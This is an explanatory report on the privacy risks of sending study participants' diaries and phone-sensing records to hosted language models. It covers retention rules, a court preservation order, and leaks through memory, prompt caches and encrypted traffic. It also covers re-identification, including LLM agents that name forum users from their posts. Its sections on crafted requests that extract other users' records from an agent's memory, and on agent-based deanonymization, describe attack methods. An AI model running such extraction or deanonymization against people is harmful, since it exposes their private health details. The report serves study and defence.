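OpenAI has a similar healthcare addendum. Customers who have signed it can process patient data at eligible endpoints, and under two of OpenAI's special arrangements they can do so even when the company retains the text. OpenAI does not list batch jobs or files as eligible for zero retention or for those arrangements, which is why the table says "probably not". Live web search is also excluded, so a request would fall outside the contract if the model looked up a patient's medication online.

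### The 2026 dispute over the strongest models

Until June 2026, an organisation with a zero-retention agreement could apply it to any Claude model available through the API. On 9 June, Anthropic began to require 30 days' storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it calls Covered Models. The Forrester research note *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* say the company may store and review whatever customers send to these models, but they don't specify a period. The 30-day figure comes from its support articles.

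Anthropic gave a safety reason. Its classifiers had been judging requests one at a time, and some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each may look merely odd on its own. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread across sessions and accounts. Anthropic said that no employee could read the stored text by default. It said that a small group of approved reviewers could open the text in cases such as an automatic flag, and that a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

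OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across a customer's related requests while the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys. If the systems find something, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, and the customer gets the details. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI plainly saw a chance to win customers. It disagreed with Anthropic over who should hold the text, but agreed that a provider needs to look at more than one request at a time. Since OpenAI could have gained by denying this, its agreement is fairly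 good evidence that Anthropic's safety reason was sincere.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also moves the stored text into the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports feedback from more than 100 customers. Most accepted the value of monitoring, but many objected to another company holding their data, because they would have to notify their own clients, amend contracts and audit the new holder. Some also had to follow rules about who may see certain records, such as drug-safety reports, and wanted their own trained staff to examine any alert. Health researchers face a similar problem, since an ethics board has usually approved a list of the people who may read participants' entries.

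Commercial pressure also played a part. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), which covered the launch of Fable 5.1, reported that Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. The offer is in tension with the argument that detection requires storage, although Anthropic could choose which customers to trust for those few months, and its real-time classifiers kept running.

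Anthropic has since added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (31 August) and the 5.2 versions (9 November) to the models under the rule, according to its *Covered Models*. In late November the first customers began using the new safeguards (Europa Press, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, 2026), and the system entered public beta. It is available on Anthropic's own platform, that platform on Amazon's cloud, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service to follow (Pogorelec, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). Alerts contain no prompts or answers, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the stored conversations.

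The 30-day rule therefore still applies to most users of the strongest models, but organisations that qualify can avoid it by using the new system. Customers have to choose the protections, and according to Anthropic, storage in their own account, their own encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options. Batch jobs don't work under the arrangement, which closes that gap. It is less clear what happens to flagged text, because Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR", without distinguishing the older agreements from the new one.

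OpenAI's retention terms have also become more complicated since August. Customers must set up storage to use its zero-retention option with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It may then store their text in encrypted logs that no person reads unless the law requires it. When investigating severe risks, it may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

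For a sensing study, the simplest response is to use a model outside the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, is not on Anthropic's list, so a team with an older zero-retention agreement could use it without leaving a copy at the company. The new safeguards would give the team one more copy to protect, because the monitoring requires prompts to be stored in the team's own cloud account. Anthropic describes a "rolling window" of traffic but does not give its length. A hospital with a security department could manage these safeguards, but a four-person laboratory with nobody to receive the alerts would probably be better off with Sonnet 4.6.

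### The court order that suspended deletion

Both companies keep data longer when the law requires it, and this exception can be broad. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and the news publishers in the case later argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that could serve as evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection on 26 June.

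The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API accounts. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities) or API customers with zero data retention. A research team with an ordinary account immediately lost its 30-day limit, even if it had promised that limit to participants in its consent form. Teams with zero retention were not affected because OpenAI had no copy of their data to preserve.

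OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the magistrate judge approved on 9 October. OpenAI resumed deleting API data and deleted chats within 30 days, but said it still had to keep a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 in separate storage. The set presumably starts in April because OpenAI still had the previous 30 days of logs when the order came in mid-May. If a team sent student records to GPT-4.1 on an ordinary account that summer, its prompts may have stayed in that storage long after the published 30-day limit.

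The publishers also wanted to examine conversations, and in November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI had drawn the sample from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, so it contained no prompts that studies had sent through the API. It could include what people had told ChatGPT about their health in those two years, and they had no say in whether it was handed over.

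A court could now issue a similar order for text that providers no longer hold. If a hospital keeps its prompts in its own cloud account for safety monitoring, the court can order the hospital to preserve them.

### Diary entries about self-harm

Many of the cancer survivors had a history of depression, so some diary entries in a study like theirs may well mention self-harm or suicide. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged such an entry, the company could keep the text for two years instead of deleting it within the usual 30 days, and a zero-retention agreement would not prevent this. No published evidence shows how often that happens.

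Some diary entries that mention self-harm may well be flagged. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists self-harm among the topics on which the company tests Claude's compliance with its usage policy. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool with a category for statements of intent to harm oneself, so it already runs software that recognises such statements. But Anthropic's tests grade Claude's replies, and a classifier that recognises a topic need not treat it as a violation. Describing one's own suicidal thoughts does not encourage anyone else to act on them, and neither does asking a model to estimate the person's mood. Whether the two-year period applies depends on an automatic judgement, and neither company publishes the error rate of its classifiers on this sort of text.

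Diary entries about low mood alone probably won't trigger a classifier. An entry that names a method or a plan seems more likely to, particularly in a long prompt full of other people's distress. OpenAI's rule is vaguer than Anthropic's because it lets OpenAI keep logs beyond 30 days to protect "any third party from harm" without specifying whether a diarist at risk would count.

A flag would also prolong storage of more than the entry, because Anthropic applies the two-year period to the inputs and outputs of the flagged chat or session. In PULSE, one sentence by one person could therefore have prolonged storage of the whole prompt, including other survivors' cases. If the model had written the mention of self-harm into its running notes, the classifiers would have screened it again with each later request about that person.

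Before a study starts, a team could estimate roughly how many diary entries might be flagged for retention. Researchers could invent entries that resemble what participants might say, run them through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which keeps no logs or stored state, and count how many score highly. The result would be only a guide, because the classifiers OpenAI uses to decide on retention may work differently, and Anthropic's are separate systems. Withholding high-scoring entries during the real study would avoid most of the risk, but in a study of depression those are the entries researchers most need to assess.

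## Leaks between users of a shared model service

Retention rules limit how long a copy of a diary entry exists, but until it is deleted, a fault or an attack can still reveal its contents to a stranger. To prevent this, the provider has to keep each customer's data separate, and each customer has to do the same for its own users, because the provider usually can't tell those users apart.

Suppose the study Dana joined grows into an app with 10,000 diarists. The app's server sends all their prompts with one API key, the secret code that identifies the paying account, so the provider sees a single customer. A promise by the provider never to mix data between organisations would protect Dana from other companies' users, but it wouldn't separate her data from that of the other 9,999 diarists.

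### Storage, and the ChatGPT fault of March 2023

The app's database probably holds everyone's entries in one table, with a code on each row for its owner. Every query for Dana's entries has to select only the rows marked P-117. If a developer leaves that condition out of the code for the weekly summary, Dana's summary may draw on strangers' diaries, and the model will still write it fluently, with no error message. Search indexes that the app keeps at the provider need the same care. They belong to the customer's account, not to the diarist, and OpenAI keeps them until the customer deletes them.

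Even a correct query can return the wrong person's data, as happened at ChatGPT in March 2023. ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and many users' requests shared a pool of connections to it. Each connection returned replies in the order the requests were sent. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the next request on that connection received the leftover reply. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the reply was the kind of data the software expected, and ChatGPT showed it to the wrong person. The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library, and began affecting ChatGPT when OpenAI changed its server at 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March and cancellations jumped.

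According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a bug let some users see titles from another person's chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details were names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards. OpenAI did not publish the number of people affected. It believed that very few people's details were actually revealed, because another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

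OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch and notified the people affected. It also added a check that data returned from Redis matches the user who requested it. The diary app could do the same by comparing the owner's code on each record with the code of the person whose prompt it is building. That check would also catch a query with a missing condition, which PULSE's separate processes might not.

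### Retrieval and memory

Many apps search a person's past entries and put the most relevant ones in the prompt. Some also keep a memory, meaning notes or past exchanges saved for later requests. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how three widely used systems separate people's memories. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the user's account. The diary app can't rely on this because its diarists have no accounts with the provider. Mem0, a memory service for developers, keeps all users' memories in the same physical store and filters each search by user ID.

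Filters like these can fail. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test of a store shared by several AI agents, with rules about which records each could read. Searching by meaning returned forbidden records in 72 of 164 attempts that the rules should have blocked, and missed permitted records in 4 of 28 attempts. When software used the customer's key to request records by ID, it got all 164 forbidden records. These agents were cooperating with each other, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a diary app would leak. But an app that relies on its one API key to protect individual diarists has much the same weakness.

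*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents whose users all shared one memory with no filter. One of them, EHRAgent, answers clinicians' questions about health records. For each new question, it finds the four most similar past questions and puts them in the prompt as examples. The researchers loaded its memory with 200 questions based on a research database of intensive-care records, so no live patients were involved. They then sent it 30 requests designed to extract the stored questions and recovered 50 of the 200. From the other agent, which handles shopping, they recovered 26 of 200.

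The 30 requests pulled 55 different stored questions into EHRAgent's prompts, and the agent revealed 50 of them. The shopping agent revealed 26 of the 27 pulled into its prompts. The leak was therefore limited mainly by how many records the search step fetched, rather than by the model. The requests extracted more questions when the memory was larger or when the agent fetched more examples at a time. They extracted fewer when EHRAgent matched questions by meaning instead of by spelling (20 instead of 50, with one method).

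Both agents ran on GPT-4o. Newer models may refuse such requests more often, but an app shouldn't depend on that. The researchers propose separate memory for each user and each session. If Dana's prompts can contain only Dana's entries, a request that tricks the model can reveal only what she wrote. This fix wouldn't work for a live version of PULSE, because its peer cases come from other people.

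One user's data can reach another through ordinary use, without an attacker, according to work by Yang and colleagues cited in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026). It can also be hard for people to check what an assistant has stored about them. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, questions about specific personal attributes recovered about 20% more stored memory than the agents' memory pages showed. Someone who cleared such a page might reasonably think everything was gone.

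### Prompt caching and the 2025 audit

Prompt caching happens on the provider's machines, where the app's filters have no effect. Before a model answers, it computes intermediate numbers for every token in the prompt. If many prompts begin with the same instructions, the provider can save the numbers for that opening and reuse them, so the reply starts sooner and the customer pays less. Reuse starts at the first token and stops where the prompts first differ.

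If unrelated customers share a cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An outsider learns only whether a guess was right, because the reply contains none of the other person's text. Nobody is likely to guess Dana's sentence about Maya word for word, but a prompt built like a form is easier to guess because the instructions may be known and a field such as cancer type has few possible values.

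In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for shared caches in September and early October 2024. They acted as both victim and attacker from their own accounts, using prompts of 5,000 random letters. For each test they collected 250 response times for prompts that shared their first 95% with one the "victim" had just sent, and 250 for prompts that matched no earlier prompt. Without a shared cache, the two sets of times should be similar. The team counted a cache as detected only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They tested a single user first, then two users in the same organisation, then two in different organisations.

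They detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared one only within each organisation, as its documentation stated, and OpenAI had the same limit for its chat model GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's wider sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. This matters for diaries because an app that builds a search index of entries must send every entry to an embedding model. But the team detected the sharing there only after the "victim" had sent the same prompt 25 times, and an app would normally send an entry for indexing once.

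The test could also miss caches. DeepSeek's replies included the number of tokens read from its cache, which it kept separate for each user, but the response times showed no difference. Some of the other providers may therefore have had caches that the audit didn't find.

Gu and colleagues also tried to recover unknown prompts piece by piece but found no practical method. One wrong token ends the match, and the service caches each guess, which spoils later measurements. Short prompts were also harder to detect, with results falling towards chance as length dropped well below 1,000 tokens. Gu and colleagues don't rule out a better attack, and they think known templates with blanks for personal information are an easier target.

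Gu and colleagues told the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which would prevent this kind of leak between people. They expect this to keep much of the speed benefit of caching, since different users rarely send long identical openings. However, the savings from sharing a cache could be considerable in an app where every prompt starts with the same long instructions.

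### Cache rules in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now keep each organisation's cache separate, but by default they don't give each diarist in an app a separate cache. The table combines the current rules from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Prompt caching*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the provider caches a prompt | By default; on GPT-5.6 and later, from 1,024 tokens | On ordinary requests, only if the customer's software asks |
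| Who shares the cache | One organisation, within one processing region | One workspace (a subdivision of an organisation); the whole organisation on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version of the service |
| How long it lasts | On GPT-5.6 and later, at least 30 minutes or 12 hours, as the customer chooses; never more than 24 hours | 5 minutes or 1 hour, starting again with each use |
| What it holds | The intermediate numbers, which OpenAI may store encrypted on the machine that runs the model | The intermediate numbers and a coded fingerprint of the text, in memory only |
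| How an app can separate its users | A different cache key for each user | Separate workspaces, or no caching of personal text |

When OpenAI introduced caching, it always removed entries within an hour of their last use, but it has since lengthened that limit. Neither company's cache holds the diary text itself, but it holds numbers computed from that text, and while they remain cached they can reveal whether a guess at the text is right.

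Another diarist could put Dana at risk only if they could send chosen text through the app and time the reply. An app that offers only mood sliders gives little opportunity for this, while a chat feature gives more. With OpenAI, the app can assign each diarist a cache key, which the company says helps prevent this sort of probing. With either provider, the app can also put the shared instructions first and end the cached part there, so that the provider never caches the personal text. This loses little of the savings from caching if the app makes only one request per person per day. A system like PULSE, which calls the model several times per prediction, would save more money by caching the personal text, but would then need another way to keep users' cached text separate.

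### A gateway with one account for everyone

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) shows how the first level of isolation can hold while the second fails. OpenRouter is a gateway service that passes its customers' requests to many model providers. By default it uses its own account with each provider, so its customers are in the same position as the 10,000 diarists. In November and December 2025, Fahey compared requests sent directly to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks with requests sent through OpenRouter, taking 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement.

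Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI did not share a cache between accounts that sent requests directly, but all three shared one between users who went through OpenRouter. Groq's replies reported cache hits for 100% of the probes from a second OpenRouter user, and response times at Fireworks also clearly showed sharing. OpenAI's hit rate was only 4.8%, or about 12 of 250 probes, but the prompts were random letters, so even a few hits were very unlikely to be coincidence. The sharing stopped when the OpenRouter users supplied their own keys for the providers.

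The providers' isolation had worked as designed, but it applied only between accounts, and OpenRouter had put strangers into the same account. Fahey reported the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond after Fahey sent an invitation. A study team that uses a gateway can avoid the problem by supplying its own provider keys, though it would still have to separate its participants from one another.

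Running a model in-house doesn't remove these leaks, because the team takes on the provider's job of preventing them. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested a consumer system for serving language models to several clients. In all 200 trials, the system restored one client's saved conversation state to another, and in 126 of them the model then reproduced a secret from it. The other 74 were no safer, because the state had already reached the wrong client. The paper describes two separate repairs. The server must check permission before it restores a saved conversation, and it must isolate its cache, which showed the same timing leak as the hosted services.

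### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who can watch a network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can't read encrypted messages but can see how large each one is and when it passes. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time, so each answer produces a long series of message sizes and timings.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the encrypted traffic from a chat with a language model reveals its subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then recorded the encrypted answers from 28 models and trained classifiers to pick out the ones about money laundering. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a measure where 100% means perfect sorting.

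Sensitive conversations are rare in real traffic, so the researchers also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the target subject, money laundering. That would be 100 in a million conversations. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could pick out between 5 and 20 of the 100 with no false alarms. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, finding five would mean flagging about 450 conversations, nearly all of them about something else. These are projections from a much smaller test, on one subject and on models that are now old. The researchers did not try to detect questions about depression, but their method is not specific to money laundering.

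OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding filler of random length to streamed answers. On GPT-4o mini at Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the filler probably ends the practical risk for now, though better techniques could bring it back. Sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but on GPT-4o mini at OpenAI, the classifier's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding dummy messages also helped, but required two to three times the traffic.

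A diary app can avoid much of this by design. If Dana's phone connects to the provider through the app's server, someone watching the provider's end sees the traffic of 10,000 people mixed together. The server can also wait for the complete answer before sending anything to her phone, so there is no series of small pieces to analyse. The answer's total length may still hint at the result. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that the length of an answer, and therefore the time it takes, can depend on which category the model has chosen. If the app shows a paragraph of advice when it marks someone as "worsened" and a single line otherwise, an observer could learn the result from the answer's size. Making all answers the same length would prevent that.

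### Known leaks of diary and sensing data

None of these tests and incident reports documents a leak of phone-sensing or diary data through a model API. The March 2023 fault affected consumer ChatGPT, and some of the exposed chat titles may well have concerned health. The experiments used random letters, research records or general questions.

That is fairly weak evidence that no such leak has happened. The victim would not notice someone probing a shared cache. If the diary app put a stranger's entry in Dana's prompt, the model would probably work it into a plausible summary, and Dana might think the summary was just poor. The app's staff could confirm the mistake only if they had recorded which entries went into each prompt.

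## Re-identifying people from de-identified diaries and sensing records

If a leak exposed Dana's entry to a stranger, the researchers could point out that it was labeled only with the code P-117. PULSE relied on the same safeguard. *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* reports that device makers and fitness networks go further and maintain that sharing de-identified activity data poses no privacy risk. The actual risk depends on the kind of data, how many people the record could belong to, and what the person looking already knows.

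### How few facts single a person out

Information theory can measure, in bits, how much a fact narrows down who someone is. A fact true of one person in two carries one bit, and a fact true of one in 1,000 carries about ten. Picking one person out of 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits, because 2 to the power of 20.5 is roughly 1.5 million. Four unrelated facts can be enough if each is true of only one person in 35.

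A few phone locations with known times can single someone out. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people, with positions known to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four such points were enough to identify 95% of the people as unique in the data. Some points add little, since someone who is at home at midnight is usually still there at 2 a.m. Making the records coarser gives little protection. Uniqueness fell only as about the tenth root of the resolution, so records ten times coarser would keep nearly 80% of the uniqueness, and halving it would take records about 1,000 times coarser.

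People are only slightly harder to single out in a location dataset that covers more people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, three known location points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full dataset of one million. Two points singled out 69% of the million. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports a lower figure for records from Shenzhen, where four points singled out about 75% of frequent callers and more points raised this only to about 80%.

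To name the person behind a unique record, an attacker has to learn from another source where that person was at some of the recorded times, perhaps from tagged photos or a shared calendar. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how this happened with New York's published taxi trips. People worked out the cab numbers behind the published codes, which made it possible to track celebrities' rides using paparazzi photographs that showed cab numbers.

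Since prompts like Dana's contain no location points, these results apply mainly to the raw records on the study's own server and to datasets that researchers share. *EmoPhone* (2026), a shared dataset of phone and wearable records for studying emotion, shifts each participant's longitude by a fixed random amount. This hides the true locations but keeps the distances between places, so home and work still show up as clusters. Someone who knows that a participant lives 4 kilometres from the office and 11 from the gym could search for that pattern.

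The *EmoPhone* team also replaced the phone numbers in call records with MD5 hashes, fixed codes computed from the digits, and stated that nobody can recover the originals. But unless the team mixed in a secret value before hashing, an attacker could use an ordinary graphics card to hash every possible ten-digit number within seconds and look up the matching code.

### Matching sensor records, in the laboratory and outside it

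Body signals and movement can also distinguish people without any location data. In *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies that tried to recognise people from wearable data. The algorithms typically picked the right person 86% to 100% of the time, and 1 to 300 seconds of recording could be enough. The review's 2022 preprint describes one study that recognised all 30 people from ten seconds of wristband data, and another that recognised 96% of 51 people from 50 seconds of data recorded while they brushed their teeth.

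Such figures may well overstate the everyday risk. All but four of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the largest had 421. Most recorded each person in a single session or in sessions close together, so the algorithms were not tested on changes such as new shoes or a sore knee. Every study also had a complete list of its participants, which a stranger with a stolen file would lack. Chikwetu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that matching two recordings counts as re-identification only when someone can attach a name. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* calls the wearable results "pseudo-reidentification".

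A much larger test supports a good part of this objection. *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES* (Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu, 2025) used three minutes of wrist-movement data per person, recorded during walking in a national US health survey. When the training and test seconds came from the same mix of days, the best model picked the right person out of 13,367 in 41% of cases. When the test seconds came from a later day, the best model correctly identified 5.2% of 10,770 people, and the simplest identified about three people in total.

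Re-identification works better in small groups. With 100 people and 30 minutes of walking from each, the model still identified the right person 59% of the time on a later day. Many sensing studies are about that size, and the PULSE test had only 50 people. Anyone with the participant list and a labelled sample of each person's movement could do the same matching as the laboratory.

In *Beyond Screen Time*, Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026) used simpler data on which of a few monitored apps people opened, when, and in what order. They split each person's log into an earlier and a later half and ranked all the later halves by their similarity to each earlier one. A person's own later half ranked first for 22% of 243 Danish teenagers, 22% of 262 users recruited in Germany and 15% of 1,467 users worldwide. Guessing would have been right less than half a percent of the time. When they used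 only the times of day at which people opened the apps, the rates were 19%, 14% and 8%. Time zones probably helped identify people in the worldwide group, because the logs recorded every time in UTC.

The method always returns a match, so about four in five of its matches were wrong, and the results don't show whether an attacker could tell which ones were correct. Even so, the results contradict the judgment of the institution that assessed the German study. It waived a formal ethics vote partly because it considered the data unsuitable for identifying individuals.

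The objection is therefore mostly right when a stranger has only a file of readings and must search a whole population. Daily totals such as "time at home: 21.3 hours" contain far less detail than raw movement data, so they are probably even harder to match to a person, though none of these tests used them.

### What language models get from text

Diaries are easier to trace than sensing records because they can be compared with text written by or about people under their real names. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched the human labellers' answer for 85.5% of traits, at about a hundredth of the cost. In one example, the model placed a commuter in Melbourne because of a complaint about waiting for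 a "hook turn", a manoeuvre used there. The labellers had mostly inferred the traits from the comments too, so the score measures agreement with careful readers rather than accuracy.

Every trait narrows down who a person could be, even without a name. Location, gender and date of birth alone single out about half of the US population, according to earlier research that Staab and colleagues cite.

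Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified people by name from their online posts. They had a model summarise each person's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. They first tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the team could check the agent's answers. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the others. It correctly named 67% of the users (its recall), and 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

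To search among thousands of accounts, the team built a fixed sequence of four steps. A model extracts revealing details from each person's text, software fetches the most similar candidates, a stronger model chooses among them, and the last step ranks the matches by confidence so the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

| Test | Searched among | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, by web-searching agent | The open web | 67% of 338 | 90% |
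| Scientists' interview transcripts, by the same kind of agent | The open web | 27% of 33 | 82% |
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | About 89,000 accounts | 45% of 987 | 99% |
| Reddit users, comments from before and after a one-year gap | 10,000 profiles | About a third of 5,000 | 99% |
| Reddit film fans, from one forum to others | 9,781 profiles | 2.8% of 9,781 | 99% |

On the LinkedIn test, an older method that compares lists of attributes without a language model reached 0.1%. The experiments used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger models have since replaced them.

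These figures don't transfer directly to diaries. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are probably less guarded than most, and Lermen and colleagues accept that this may have inflated their recall. They expect precision to carry over better, since a careful attacker can decline to guess. The interview transcripts, which Anthropic published in partly redacted form after an AI interviewer talked with 125 scientists about their work, are the closest to study data. But a scientist's project can usually be matched to a published paper, whereas a cancer survivor's bad night has no matching record online unless the person also posted about it. Lermen's team also had to judge for itself whether each name was right.

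People are easier to re-identify when they have written more. Among the film fans, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A participant who writes 80 diary entries over five weeks reveals far more than one who writes a single entry, and PULSE's running notes put weeks of material into one prompt.

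### Three people who might try

A reviewer at the model provider who opens a flagged prompt may also see which account sent it, and that could reveal that the writer is in a university's cancer study. To find the writer's name, the reviewer would then need public sources such as obituaries, fundraising pages and social media. A more useful source may be the provider's own chatbot, because a participant who uses it has an account under an email address and may have written similar things there. There is no sign that any provider compares the two. Staff who tried to identify a participant would also risk serious consequences, especially where the company logs their access, so this seems the least likely of the three.

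A thief who copies the provider's logs gets thousands of prompts at once and has unlimited time to work on them. At Lermen and colleagues' prices, trying once to re-identify each of the 50 people in the PULSE test would cost $50 to $200 in total. The thief doesn't need a participant list, only public writing or records to compare with the diaries, and can keep only the confident matches. If the thief breaks into the study's server instead, the file linking codes to email addresses may be there too, which would make matching unnecessary.

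Someone who already knows the participant, such as a former partner, a manager or a classmate, needs no outside data to re-identify them. Picking one person out of a study of 50 takes only 5.6 bits of information, which an acquaintance may already have. The acquaintance would still need to get hold of the text, but sometimes a paper includes it. Another mourner who knew that PULSE's Participant 089 had joined a cancer study could well recognise the published entry about the funeral. The same paper lists what the model inferred about 089's wish for support, so the mourner would also learn something new. In an ordinary research project, I would worry about this more than about the other two.

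### One prompt, field by field

A prompt might contain four facts about a person: age 52, thyroid cancer, 21.3 hours at home on Tuesday, and the diary line "Buried Dad this morning, then straight home to bed." A thief who obtains the prompt otherwise knows only that the writer is one of 1.5 million cancer survivors. This example assumes that one in 50 of those survivors is 52, one in 50 had thyroid cancer, one in ten stayed at home that long, and one in 30,000 buried their father that morning. It also assumes that these facts are unrelated. The table gives how many other survivors would be expected to fit the prompt. A figure far below 1 means that the writer is almost certainly the only match.

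| What the prompt contains | If the thief has location records to check | If not |
|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Everything except age | 0.1 | 1 |
| Everything except cancer type | 0.1 | 1 |
| Everything except time at home | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Everything except the diary line | 60 | 600 |
| No diary line, and age only as "50 to 59" (one in five) | 600 | 6,000 |

Removing age or cancer type adds little protection while the diary line stays, because the thief would still have only one or two people to choose between. Removing time at home adds no protection against a thief without location records, since no public source lists how long someone stayed indoors. Removing the diary line protects people far more than any other single change, but in PULSE it also reduced accuracy, most of all for mood.

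A thief can search for a burial, because an obituary gives the date and usually names the children. Age and cancer type are hard to search for but useful for confirming a guess, for instance if one of the children once raised money for thyroid treatment. Removing them would therefore leave the thief with a shortlist and no easy way to choose from it, which gives some protection even though the table shows little change. Only removing the diary line would protect against a cousin who was at the burial.

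### How well redaction works on diary text

The usual compromise is to keep the diary line and remove the identifying words. Staab and colleagues tested this by running the Reddit comments in their dataset through Microsoft's Azure language service. They deleted every place, organisation, date, age, number and person it detected, including words like "husband". GPT-4 still guessed the commenter's location correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before. Redaction cut accuracy from 85% to 44% when people had stated a trait outright, but only from 78% to 64% when a reader had to infer the trait from hints, at the middle of five difficulty levels.

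Diaries consist largely of indirect clues about people, which remain after names are removed. In Dana's entry, the software would delete "Maya" and leave the cold, the skipped dinner and the untouched laptop. In the entry about the burial, it might delete "Dad" and "this morning", which would at least make the obituary harder to find. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) describes a similar problem in therapy transcripts, where patients often reveal private facts indirectly and tools that look for names fall short. Language models are better at redaction, but the team has to send a hosted model the unredacted text first.

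Rewriting each entry in neutral words is another option. Mandal and colleagues note that nobody has tested it on conversations and that it may blur the language clinicians rely on. That would be a serious problem for health inference, because the wording of a phrase like "nothing lands anymore" is itself the symptom.

Better redaction tools may reduce the risk of re-identification. *RAT-Bench* (2026) compares 12 tools by what an attacking model can still recover from the text they redact, and uses US census data to estimate how identifiable the remaining traits make a person. It counts a person as re-identified if even one direct identifier gets through. Tools that search for names often struggled in Spanish and Chinese, but tools built on language models worked well in both, which is useful for studies whose participants don't write in English.

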